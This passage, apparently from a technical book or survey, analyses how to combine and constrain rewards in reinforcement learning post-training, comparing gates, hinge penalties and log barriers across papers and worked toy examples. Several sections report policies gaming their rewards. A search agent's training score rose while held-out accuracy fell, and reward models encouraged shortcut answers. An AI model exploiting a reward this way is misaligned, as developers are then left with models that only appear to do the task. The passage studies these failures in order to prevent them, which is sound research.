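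Whether it is a mistake to add a secondary reward instead of gating it depends on how easily the policy can earn that reward without doing the main task. Two methods for finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods combine rewards differently. *M3-AD* (2026) uses a hard gate, so the model gets no reward for naming a defect's type or location if it is wrong about whether a defect exists. *AD-FM* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a location reward to a 0-or-1 reward for the right verdict. The location reward combines a score for how well the model's boxes match the true ones with a term for drawing the right number of boxes.

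With this sum, a response with the wrong verdict can get a higher reward than one with the right verdict. Suppose an image shows a defect. A response that calls the item normal but boxes the defect with a match of 0.8 gets at least 0.8, while one that reports the defect but draws badly misplaced boxes, with a match of −0.3 (the measure can be negative), gets at most 0.7 if its box count is off by two or more (own calculation). Even so, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with GRPO, adding the location reward to the verdict reward raised average accuracy on four datasets from 69.82 to 73.15 percent.

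Part of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Liao and colleagues sampled six responses for each of 500 images, all six got the same reward on 41.25 percent of the images with the verdict reward, but on only 11 percent with the location reward. When they added random noise instead of the location reward as a control, accuracy rose only to 70.22 percent, so most of the improvement depended on what the location reward measured. A model has to find the defect to draw a good box around it, which probably limits how much of this reward it can earn without a correct verdict. They did not test a gated version, so the comparison does not show whether multiplying would have worked better.

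### A search agent that learned the wrong habits

An added reward caused more trouble in a project that Verma (2026) describes in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The main reward was F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. A second reward was for grounding, meaning that the retrieved passages support the answer. Three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The total reward was a weighted sum of all five.

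By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88 percent. But exact match on held-out questions, the share of answers identical to the reference, had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated responses. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416, and Verma concluded that the reward's structure was the cause.

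The replacement keeps F1 as the main reward and multiplies everything else by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties)

Each item in the brackets has its own weight. The table compares Verma's gate with a sigmoid gate that has a cutoff of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1 (last column: own calculation):

| F1 | Verma's gate, F1 · σ(F1) | Sigmoid gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
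| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 |

Verma's gate includes a sigmoid but has no cutoff or temperature. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, σ(F1) rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so most of the gate's change comes from the other factor, F1, and the gate opens almost in proportion to correctness. Unlike an ordinary sigmoid gate, it closes completely at F1 = 0, so when every answer in a group is entirely wrong, every reward is zero and there are no differences for normalisation to enlarge.

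The gate also applies to the penalties, so a wrong answer gets no grounding reward and no deduction even for ten redundant searches. A perfect answer still scores higher than one with an F1 of 0 unless the perfect answer's weighted penalties exceed its grounding reward by more than 1.37 (own calculation).

Verma tested four changes to the design:

- With F1 as the only reward, the agent made excessive tool calls and the run collapsed. Verma stopped it at about step 600.
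- With the plain sum and no gate, the run survived but did worse and declined.
- With the gate but without Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the policy from losing its randomness too quickly, performance swung up and down, and answers that required several searches got worse.
- With a constant in place of the gate, the results were the worst of the four.

The second result complicates Verma's explanation of the original collapse. A plain sum survived in this test, so the sum alone was probably not enough to cause the breakdown at step 1,302, although it may well have caused the earlier loss of accuracy. The last result is also hard to interpret. Multiplying the other rewards by a constant only changes their weights in a plain sum, so the difference between those two runs must come from the weights, some other change or chance. The results table lists one outcome per variant, and a later chapter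 is called "Single Seeds, Honestly", so each outcome probably comes from a single run.

None of the four variants used a hard gate. Verma argues that a smooth gate is better because a 0-or-1 gate would make updates unstable near the cutoff and give nothing to an almost correct answer. The second point is sound when the gate score is graded, as F1 is, but the experiments do not test either one. (Verma also wants the reward to stay differentiable, which GRPO does not require.)

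The size of the improvement is uncertain as well. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, where an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Verma later switched to 500 questions per dataset, but two evaluations of the best gated agent at that size averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent. This unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop that Verma attributes to reward hacking.

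## When does a hinge penalty hold a limit?

A hinge penalty with a large enough slope λ is exact, meaning that the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy under the limit itself. It doesn't penalize responses within the limit, whereas a sigmoid gate can push a policy further inside the limit than the developer required.

### The price of a limit

In the toy problem, as x increases past the limit of 1, the reward rises at a rate of 4 − 2x and the penalty rises at a rate of λ. With λ = 1, the reward rises faster than the penalty until x = 1.5, so the policy settles there and violates the limit. With λ = 3, the penalty already rises faster at the limit, where the reward's rate is only 2, so the policy stops at exactly x = 1 (own calculation).

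The dividing line, 2, is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the developer loosens the limit. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 raises the best reward from 3 to about 3.02, or about 2 per unit.

The proof that a steeper hinge is exact takes a few lines. Let V(v) be the best reward available to a policy that exceeds the limit by v, and let μ be the multiplier, the slope of V at v = 0. Suppose each further unit of violation is worth no more than the one before. Then V(v) is at most V(0) + μv, and after the penalty a violating policy keeps at most

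V(0) + μv − λv

If λ is larger than μ, this is less than V(0), which the best compliant policy earns without paying any penalty.

The assumption about diminishing returns can fail when the reward contains an exploit. Suppose the toy reward is 10 at x = 3 instead of 3 (own example). The reward's slope at the limit is still 2, but with λ = 3 the exploit scores 10 − 6 = 4 after the penalty, more than the 3 available at the limit. Holding the limit now requires λ above 3.5. For a limit on each response, λ must therefore be large enough that the penalty outweighs the gain from any possible violation, including those the policy has not yet found.

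The sharp corner at the limit is essential, as it was for the tolerance function. A squared penalty, λ(x − 1)², has no corner, so x ends up above the limit of 1, at 1.25 with λ = 3 and still at 1.01 with λ = 99 (own calculation).

### Why not make the slope enormous?

Developers rarely know the multiplier in advance. On paper they could simply choose a huge λ, since every slope above μ gives the same answer. Noise changes this. Suppose the scorer measures x with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The policy then settles at these values (own calculation):

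| λ | Best x, exact measurement | Best x, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When measurements are noisy, a policy exactly at the limit appears to violate it half the time and is penalized each time. The average penalty no longer has a sharp corner at the limit, and a steep hinge pushes the policy well inside it, where noise rarely triggers the penalty.

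A large λ also makes x jump back further after it crosses the limit. If each update moves x by 0.01 times the slope, a policy just over the limit moves back by 0.01 with λ = 3 and by 0.18 with λ = 20. With λ = 20, it then needs nine updates to cross the limit again (own calculation).

### P3O: a hinge on the average cost

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm, P3O, on the exact hinge. Like *IPO*, it keeps a policy's expected total cost J within a limit d. In outline, the policy maximises

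expected reward − κ · max(0, J − d)

where κ plays the role of λ. Below the limit, P3O is ordinary PPO. Above it, the update also includes κ times the direction that lowers the cost.

P3O estimates how a new policy will change the cost from the previous policy's samples, because it has not yet run the new one. It uses the same probability ratio as PPO and clips it for both reward and cost. It then takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values for the reward and the higher for the cost, which makes both estimates conservative.

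One theorem shows that the penalised and constrained versions of each policy update have the same optimal solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. But a second theorem shows that the worst-case error from judging a new policy on situations that the old one visited grows in proportion to κ. This error also grows with the number of limits and the distance between the two policies.

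Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to choose κ. One raises it step by step during each update, up to a ceiling. The other rescales the advantages to a common range and keeps κ fixed, and they found that a single value then worked well across tasks. They also report stable learning over a wide range of κ values.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) are less optimistic in *CSPO*, writing that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large factors, and otherwise produce overcautious policies or persistent violations. The main alternative is the Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty of λ · (J − d) and raises λ while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. Its weakness is that λ adjusts with a delay, so it can still be small when violations begin and still be large after they end. *CSPO* keeps the adjustable multiplier and adds a squared hinge. The squared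 term speeds up the return to the limit but vanishes there, so the multiplier is still needed to keep the policy at the limit.

### When safe responses pay for unsafe ones

P3O limits the average cost, which suits a robot whose occasional collisions are tolerable. A language model can meet such a limit and still give many harmful responses, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though half of the responses are unsafe.

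Whether the penalty registers an unsafe response depends on whether the hinge is applied before or after averaging. If one response is 10 below the limit and another is 5 above it, a hinge on their average gives max(0, −2.5) = 0. Applying the hinge to each response and then averaging gives (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The second penalty is never smaller than the first, because a very safe response can offset an unsafe one only if the averaging comes before the hinge.

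Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, puts the hinge on each response. A cost model, trained on human judgements of harm, scores every response in a batch. The safe responses contribute only their helpfulness to the update. For an unsafe response, the update combines both objectives:

(helpfulness − λ · cost)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 15, helpfulness has a weight of 1/16 and cost a weight of 15/16, before the method's fixed scaling factors are applied (own calculation). A hinge this steep comes close to Llama 2's rule, which drops the helpfulness score when a response fails the safety cutoff.

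RePO raises λ in proportion to the average violation in each batch and never lowers it, up to a cap of 15 in one experiment and 80 in another. The finite-slope guarantee that P3O relies on may not apply here, because it normally requires some policy that meets the limit with room to spare. The average violation cannot fall below zero, so no policy has any room. RePO's equivalence proof lets λ grow without bound, so capping λ gives up the guarantee of equivalence. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports a related difficulty with a hinge on every state of a control task. The multiplier can tend to infinity in critically dangerous states, so that method uses the penalised policy's actions only as a first guess, which a second stage improves.

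Peng and colleagues trained two models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and compared RePO with Safe RLHF, a Lagrangian method that limits the average cost. GPT-4o also judged the responses, mostly on prompts from other safety datasets.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
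| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's Llama model has an average cost far below the limit of 0 because its safe responses offset its unsafe ones, which make up almost a quarter of the total according to the cost model. In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost already met the limit, although many responses were unsafe. Over five runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

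The RePO paper describes its comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation of the hinge, but the comparison doesn't isolate the hinge's effect. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released. For Llama 3.2-3B, they trained both models but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The cost model that produced the scores in the first safety column also supplied the training signal, so the GPT-4o column is better evidence.

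### The case for keeping the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the Lagrangian method with a hinge, but it applies the hinge to the average cost and keeps λ fixed. Its method, CS-RLHF, computes the mean cost of each training batch. The update includes the cost gradient, with weight λ, only if that mean is above the threshold.

Their guarantee does not require the multiplier. If rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value, a slope of R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average violation to at most ε. The proof assumes that the best compliant policy has a non-negative reward. Without that assumption, the slope must be twice as large (own calculation). The guarantee is weaker than exactness and can require a much steeper hinge. In the toy problem, where the reward is at most 4, the formula gives λ = 40 to keep the violation within 0.1, although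 any slope above 2 removes the violation entirely.

Pandit and colleagues reject per-response limits because, they argue, these would need a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". That objection applies to a literal ban on every unsafe response, but less forcefully to RePO, which penalises the average size of the violations rather than the largest one. They also use a per-response hinge after training, when their system samples ten answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its own violation.

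Scorer error is a better reason for caution. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when scores are averaged, but a hinge on each response penalizes every false alarm. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe test responses as unsafe. They attribute this to the model's sensitivity to alarming keywords and to its training on comparisons, which can push the worse of two harmless answers into the unsafe range. They trained their own cost model as a classifier on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

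CS-RLHF's costs run from 0 to 1, which also limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones. On an unbounded scale, a response with a cost of −10 can offset two with a cost of 5, but in CS-RLHF no response can have a cost below 0. Even so, a limit of 0.5 on the average cost would allow half the responses to have the maximum cost of 1 if the other half had a cost of 0 (own calculation).

To separate the effects of the hinge and the new cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy for each combination of the two. Human evaluators then judged the responses to the 200 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set:

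| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The hinge added 10.5 points of safety with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. With 200 prompts, such a difference is uncertain by about 9 points either way (own calculation), so the first gain is only just distinguishable from chance. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, produced the same ranking of the four policies.

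The published settings make it unclear whether the hinge penalty was ever zero. They include λ = 20 and thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but a cost between 0 and 1 can never fall below a negative threshold. Taken literally, these settings would make the penalty rise linearly with cost across the whole range. The minus signs may be an error, since the paper elsewhere treats costs below 0.5 as safe.

In a separate test of the slope λ by Pandit and colleagues, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe when λ varied between 3 and 10. When λ was fixed at 30, all responses moved into the safe region, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. In the noise-free theory, raising the slope above the multiplier would not reduce helpfulness. The loss fits the noisy version better, where an overly steep hinge drives the policy away from borderline responses.

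Neither paper compares its method with the other's, and the two used different cost models and test prompts. RePO's experiments are good evidence that an average limit still allows unsafe responses, but they do not show how a per-response hinge performs when its scorer flags many safe responses as unsafe.

### A hinge with a rounded corner

The logarithm of a sigmoid gate is a smooth hinge. For a distance z from the cutoff,

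log σ(z) = −log(1 + e^(−z))

Far below the cutoff this is almost equal to z, and far above it is almost 0 (own calculation):

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge penalty, λ = 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log σ(z) | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| Slope of log σ(z) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

With a temperature, τ · log σ((s − c)/τ) approaches the hinge as τ shrinks to zero.

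Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived this function from probability theory in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, in which people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, so a response with reward r is good with probability σ(r − r_ref).

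Next they consider training that maximises a reward u minus γ times a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best policy for that objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(u/γ). With γ = 1, the developer would like to multiply it by the probability that the response is good, because that gives the original model's distribution over good responses only. The two factors match if

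u = log σ(r − r_ref)

For other values of γ, the same u multiplies the original probability by the sigmoid gate raised to the power 1/γ.

The factor e^(u/γ) also explains why a per-response hinge is not exact in this kind of training. A violation of size v multiplies a response's relative probability by e^(−λv/γ). With λ = 3 and γ = 1, a violation of 1 makes the response about 20 times rarer (own calculation), but no finite slope reduces its probability to zero.

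The transformation sharply reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. With γ = 1, training on the raw reward boosts the second response ten times as much as the first, while training on the transformed reward boosts it only 1.01 times as much.

The transformation also provides a way to combine goals. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the response, the probability that a response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding the two transformed rewards favours responses that are both helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats each reference with probability 0.9 with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99.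 The raw rewards have the same sum for both responses, but the transformed rewards have a higher sum for the first, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45).

This "and" is soft. Once a response is above its helpfulness reference, further improvement in helpfulness can add at most 0.69, so it cannot make up for a large shortfall in safety. But when a response is well below both references, the two terms are nearly straight lines, and gaining a point of helpfulness offsets losing almost a point of safety (own calculation). The slope there is always close to 1, and the developer has no λ to raise above a multiplier. Instead, the developer sets priorities through the references. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that term level off sooner, which leaves more of the training pressure on safety.

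Wang and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO and two reward models of 220 million parameters each. The reference for helpfulness was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, and the reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two larger models judged the results. The transformed reward beat the raw one at every level of drift from the starting model. It also reduced two shortcuts the raw reward had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

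When both goals were combined, the sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. It did so even when the system only picked the best of several samples from the starting model. Such samples leave little room for reward hacking, so the gain probably came from the "and" effect.

Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed cutoff of 0 did worse than the raw reward, because a Bradley–Terry reward of 0 can be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. This happens because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves all the preferences unchanged.

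### A ramp with a floor

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes overlong answers with a capped hinge. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes the penalty as a reward that declines gradually, at a chosen slope and down to a floor, once a response exceeds a maximum length. An answer slightly over the limit therefore loses only a little reward.

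The floor protects training from an enormous penalty on one extremely long response, but it also limits the penalty for any violation. In the toy problem, moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises the reward from 3 to 4. If the total penalty can never exceed 0.5, the reward at x = 2 is still at least 3.5, so the policy moves there however steep the ramp is (own calculation). Similarly, if extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 30 to 90 percent, and the reward for a correct answer is 1, the expected reward rises by 0.6, so a maximum deduction of 0.5 will not keep the policy within the length limit.

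Responses beyond the end of the ramp all receive the same penalty, so the reward does not favour the shorter ones among them. *DAPO* also discards every prompt on which the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. This stops group normalisation from enlarging reward differences that come from length alone, but it also means the ramp cannot shorten answers to prompts that the model already solves every time.

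## What does a log barrier add, and where does it break?

A hinge penalty has no effect until a policy breaks its limit. A log barrier pushes back earlier, and pushes harder the closer the policy gets. In the toy problem, the policy maximises 4x − x² + log(1 − x)/t, so it settles where the reward's slope equals the barrier's:

4 − 2x = 1/(t · (1 − x))

| t | Best x | Reward lost | Barrier's slope at the best x |
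|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.866 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.098 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 2.01 |

(The figures are own calculations, and the loss is relative to the reward of 3 at the limit.)

As the last column shows, the barrier's main advantage over a hinge is that the developer does not need to know the limit's multiplier, which is 2 here. The barrier's slope grows without bound as x approaches 1, so it matches the reward's slope somewhere inside the limit, however steep the reward is. The size of an exploit beyond the limit doesn't matter either, because the barrier has no finite value there. But the policy gives up a little reward at every finite t.

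### IPO's bound

IPO applies the barrier to average costs. If J₁ to J_m are the average costs and d₁ to d_m their limits, the policy maximises

L + Σ log(dᵢ − Jᵢ)/t

where L is PPO's clipped objective. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy loses at most m/t of L compared with the best policy within the limits. In the toy problem, with one limit and t = 10, the bound is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.098.

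The proof turns the barrier into a set of multipliers. Call dᵢ − Jᵢ the slack of limit i. Where the barrier objective has zero gradient, a Lagrangian with multipliers 1/(t · slack) also has zero gradient. Each limit adds its multiplier times its slack, or 1/t, to that Lagrangian, so m limits add m/t. If the policy maximises the Lagrangian, no policy within the limits can beat it by more than m/t.

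The theorem assumes the policy has some slack on every limit. The proof also treats any point with a zero gradient as the maximum of the Lagrangian. That is correct for a concave problem such as the toy one, but training a neural network can stop at a local maximum well inside the limit and fall short of the optimum by far more than m/t. L is also an estimate based on the previous policy's samples, so the bound does not cover the reward the new policy earns.

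Liu and colleagues found that a larger t raised both reward and cost but slowed convergence, and they suggest using binary search to find a good value. Over ten runs on each of three simulated control tasks, IPO earned more reward at a lower cost than constrained policy optimisation, an older method that stopped improving once it met the limit. A Lagrangian method matched IPO on the apple-and-bomb task, although its results varied more during training, and did worse than IPO on the other two tasks.

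### Dividing by the slack

The factor on each cost's gradient, 1/(t · slack), grows as the slack shrinks, but nobody knows the slack exactly. The developer has to estimate it from sampled runs, and near the limit even a small error changes the update a great deal. Take the limit of 0.1 bombs per run with t = 20, and suppose each estimate comes from 1,000 runs with at most one bomb each, all counted equally (own calculation):

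| True average | Correct factor on the cost gradient | Typical bomb count in 1,000 runs | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 43 to 57 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 0.09 | 5 | 81 to 99 | 2.6 to 50 |

With a factor of 50, the cost gradient can be much larger than the reward gradient for that update. When the true average is 0.09, about one batch in seven contains 100 or more bombs. The estimated slack is then zero or negative, so the logarithm is undefined even though the policy is within its limit.

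An error e in the slack changes 1/slack by about e/slack². Because e shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, the number of runs needed to estimate 1/slack to a fixed accuracy grows with 1/slack⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) derive this fourth power in their formal analysis of barrier policy gradients, *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*.

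Ni and Kamgarpour's main result is a proof that, with high probability, every policy during training meets every limit, whereas most guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning cover only the final policy or the average violation over training. The slack also never falls below a constant divided by t, which keeps the required number of runs finite.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The developer must know a starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare.
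- Near the limits, there must always be some change to the policy that increases the slack on all the nearby limits at once. Without this condition, the policy can get exponentially close to a limit as t grows.
- The algorithm must take smaller steps as the slack shrinks, using cautious estimates of the slack to set their size.

Staying safe throughout training also takes more data. The number of samples the method needs to get within ε of the best reward grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. The closest comparable method needs 1/ε⁴, but it only ensures that violations average out to zero. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about a million times as much data, compared with ten thousand times for the other method. The proof that the policy gets close to the best reward needs a further assumption, which fails for softmax policies as they become deterministic.

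"Safe" here refers to the expected cost, so a single run can still hit a bomb. In a small grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour found that IPO also stayed within its limit throughout training, but only after they tuned its step size by hand. Their own algorithm set its step size from the samples.

### On the wrong side of the limit

Once the average cost exceeds the limit, the barrier is undefined. Its gradient formula still gives a number, but with the wrong sign. At an average of 0.11 bombs, the slack is −0.01 and the factor is −5, so the update makes bombs more likely (own calculation). An implementation therefore needs a separate rule for policies that exceed the limit.

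Language models often start training above the cost limit. Both models in the RePO experiments began with average costs well above it, so a log barrier on the average would have been undefined at the first update. A developer could first bring the average below the limit by other means, such as a hinge penalty, but a barrier on each response would still become undefined as soon as one response exceeded the limit.

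Some researchers who train robots temporarily loosen the limit until the current policy satisfies it. Others change the log barrier so that it has a value everywhere.

### A quadratic beyond the switch

Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use a relaxed log barrier, which they took from trajectory optimisation. Let z be the distance to the limit, negative after a violation, and let δ be a small distance chosen by the developer:

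B(z) = log z, if z > δ

B(z) = log δ − ½ · [((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1], if z ≤ δ

The two pieces have the same value, log δ, and the same slope, 1/δ, where they meet. The slope reaches 2/δ at the limit and keeps increasing linearly beyond it, so the gradient pushes a violating policy back towards the limit, more strongly for worse violations.

Because the slope at the limit is now finite, the multiplier matters again. A barrier with weight α holds the limit only if its slope there, 2α/δ, is at least as large as the multiplier. In the toy problem with α = 0.1, the best x is 0.95 for δ = 0.05, exactly 1 for δ = 0.1 and 1.22 for δ = 0.2 (own calculation).

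The relaxed barrier can score individual responses, including failures. For the earlier group of eight failing responses, a relaxed barrier with a very small δ would give the best response an advantage of 1.36 and the worst −1.81 after GRPO's normalisation (own calculation). It acts most strongly on the worst response, whereas the hinge treated the two evenly and the sharp sigmoid acted mainly on the best.

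Kim and colleagues used a log barrier to shape how a 45-kilogram four-legged robot moves. They set bounds on joint angles, body height, foot clearance, step timing and several other quantities, and gave every barrier term a weight of 0.1. They used a separate value model for the barrier reward and normalised its advantages before adding them to those of the ordinary reward. The normalisation keeps a few huge penalties from dominating training. It also cancels the shared weight of 0.1, so the normalisation sets the balance between the barrier and the ordinary reward.

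For most quantities, δ was 10 to 30 percent of the allowed range. Halving or doubling it did not noticeably change how well the simulated robot followed speed commands, but extreme values caused odd movements such as exaggerated foot lifting. On hardware, the robot climbed a 58-centimetre step and a second version climbed a 67-centimetre one. Each succeeded in all five attempts, without cameras or other terrain sensors. In simulation, the robot learned to walk in fewer iterations than with a baseline that lacked both the barrier and the preset gait, so the comparison does not isolate the barrier's effect. Kim and colleagues, who wanted to guide the robot's style and were willing to tolerate some violations, did not test a plain log barrier.

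A relaxed barrier tolerates occasional violations, which is a problem when one violation can break the machine. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a one-legged robot to do a front flip. After landing forces broke a gear in early tests, they put a relaxed barrier on the transmission load. They warn that impacts are so brief that a policy can accept an occasional overload in exchange for more reward later. So they also ended the training episode with 50 percent probability whenever the load passed a critical threshold, which amounts to a randomised hard gate.

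### A barrier that fades at the limit

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, keep the early push but cap the penalty. Their method, DeCap, limits quantities such as joint acceleration in a humanoid robot. The penalty begins at 70 percent of the limit. Let u run from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit. They take the log barrier −log(1 − u) and pass it through the saturating function 1 − e^(−κy), which gives

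1 − (1 − u)^κ

The logarithm cancels out. With κ = 2, their main setting, what remains is a parabola that flattens as it reaches the limit (own calculation, with slopes per unit of the limit):

| Share of the limit | 70% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier, penalty | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Unbounded |
| Log barrier, slope | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 | Unbounded |
| Bounded barrier, penalty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1 |
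| Bounded barrier, slope | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

DeCap multiplies this penalty by a maximum of 0.25 for the lower body or 0.5 for the upper body. The result is the probability of ending the run at that step, which forfeits all later reward. Beyond the limit, the probability rises again with the size of the violation.

Because a bounded barrier's push fades near the limit, the policy no longer has a stable point just inside it. In the toy problem, with a bounded barrier of height 0.8 that begins at x = 0.7, the best x within the limit is 0.7 (own calculation). But a policy that starts above about 0.87 gains more from raising x than it loses to the flattening penalty, so it climbs to the limit. With a height of 0.6, the best x is at the limit. In both cases, only the separate penalty for violations can stop the policy from going past the limit. A log barrier with t = 10 brings the policy to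 0.952 from any starting point inside the limit.

This effect is less clear-cut when a policy's actions vary a lot from step to step, because some of them cross the limit and incur the penalty beyond it. In simulation, DeCap kept violations rare. Panchal and colleagues compared it with N-IPO, their reproduction of a log-barrier method, and with CaT, which ends runs at random, but only after a violation. The first four columns give the percentage of time steps at which at least one joint broke its limit. Action rate is how fast the policy's commands change.

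| Method | Upper-body acceleration | Lower-body acceleration | Upper-body action rate | Lower-body action rate | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-IPO | 0.89 | 3.22 | 0.15 | 1.22 | 32.0 |
| CaT | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 34.2 |
| Smoothness rewards | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 36.0 |
| DeCap, κ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 35.0 |

DeCap's advantage over CaT in the upper body probably comes mostly from its separate, tighter limits there, rather than from its barrier. CaT used the looser lower-body limits everywhere. The average upper-body action rate was 1.63 with CaT, 0.83 with DeCap's separate limits but no barrier, and 0.65 with both. In the only comparison that isolates the barrier, which covered three training runs, adding it improved all eight smoothness measures, some only slightly. Ordinary smoothness penalties in the reward, with no limits, came close to DeCap on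 violations and earned a slightly higher return.

The results also depended on the barrier's settings. Raising κ from 2 to 3 cut violations to 0.05 percent of steps or less but increased the error in following speed commands from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second, and at κ = 6 the error reached 0.38. Panchal and colleagues attribute this to the flat penalty, which is almost the same deep in the margin as at the limit. Starting the penalty earlier was not always safer. When they started it at 50 percent of the limit, training collapsed and the upper body broke its acceleration limit in 3.5 percent of steps.

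### IPO and P3O on the same tasks

The benchmark in the *CSPO* paper includes both IPO and P3O, the method that puts an exact hinge on the average cost. Belouadah and colleagues ran each method five times on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. IPO finished above the limit on eight tasks, with average costs from 25.6 to 34.7, though on two of them the excess was within the margin of error.

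On Hopper, a one-legged running task, IPO had a lower return than P3O (186 against 1,255) and a higher cost (27.1 against 24.4). IPO's returns were often competitive on other tasks. On PointGoal, a navigation task, its return of 23.4 was close to the 23.8 of CSPO, the method the paper proposes, but its cost was higher, at 27.5 against 23.7.

In theory, a log barrier keeps the policy within the limit, so these overruns point to a failure in practice. Belouadah and colleagues note that IPO needs a starting policy within the limit. A strict log barrier is undefined beyond the limit, where IPO ended, so the implementation must have used some fallback there. If the strength of the fallback's push is capped, it can be too weak to hold the limit, as a hinge can.

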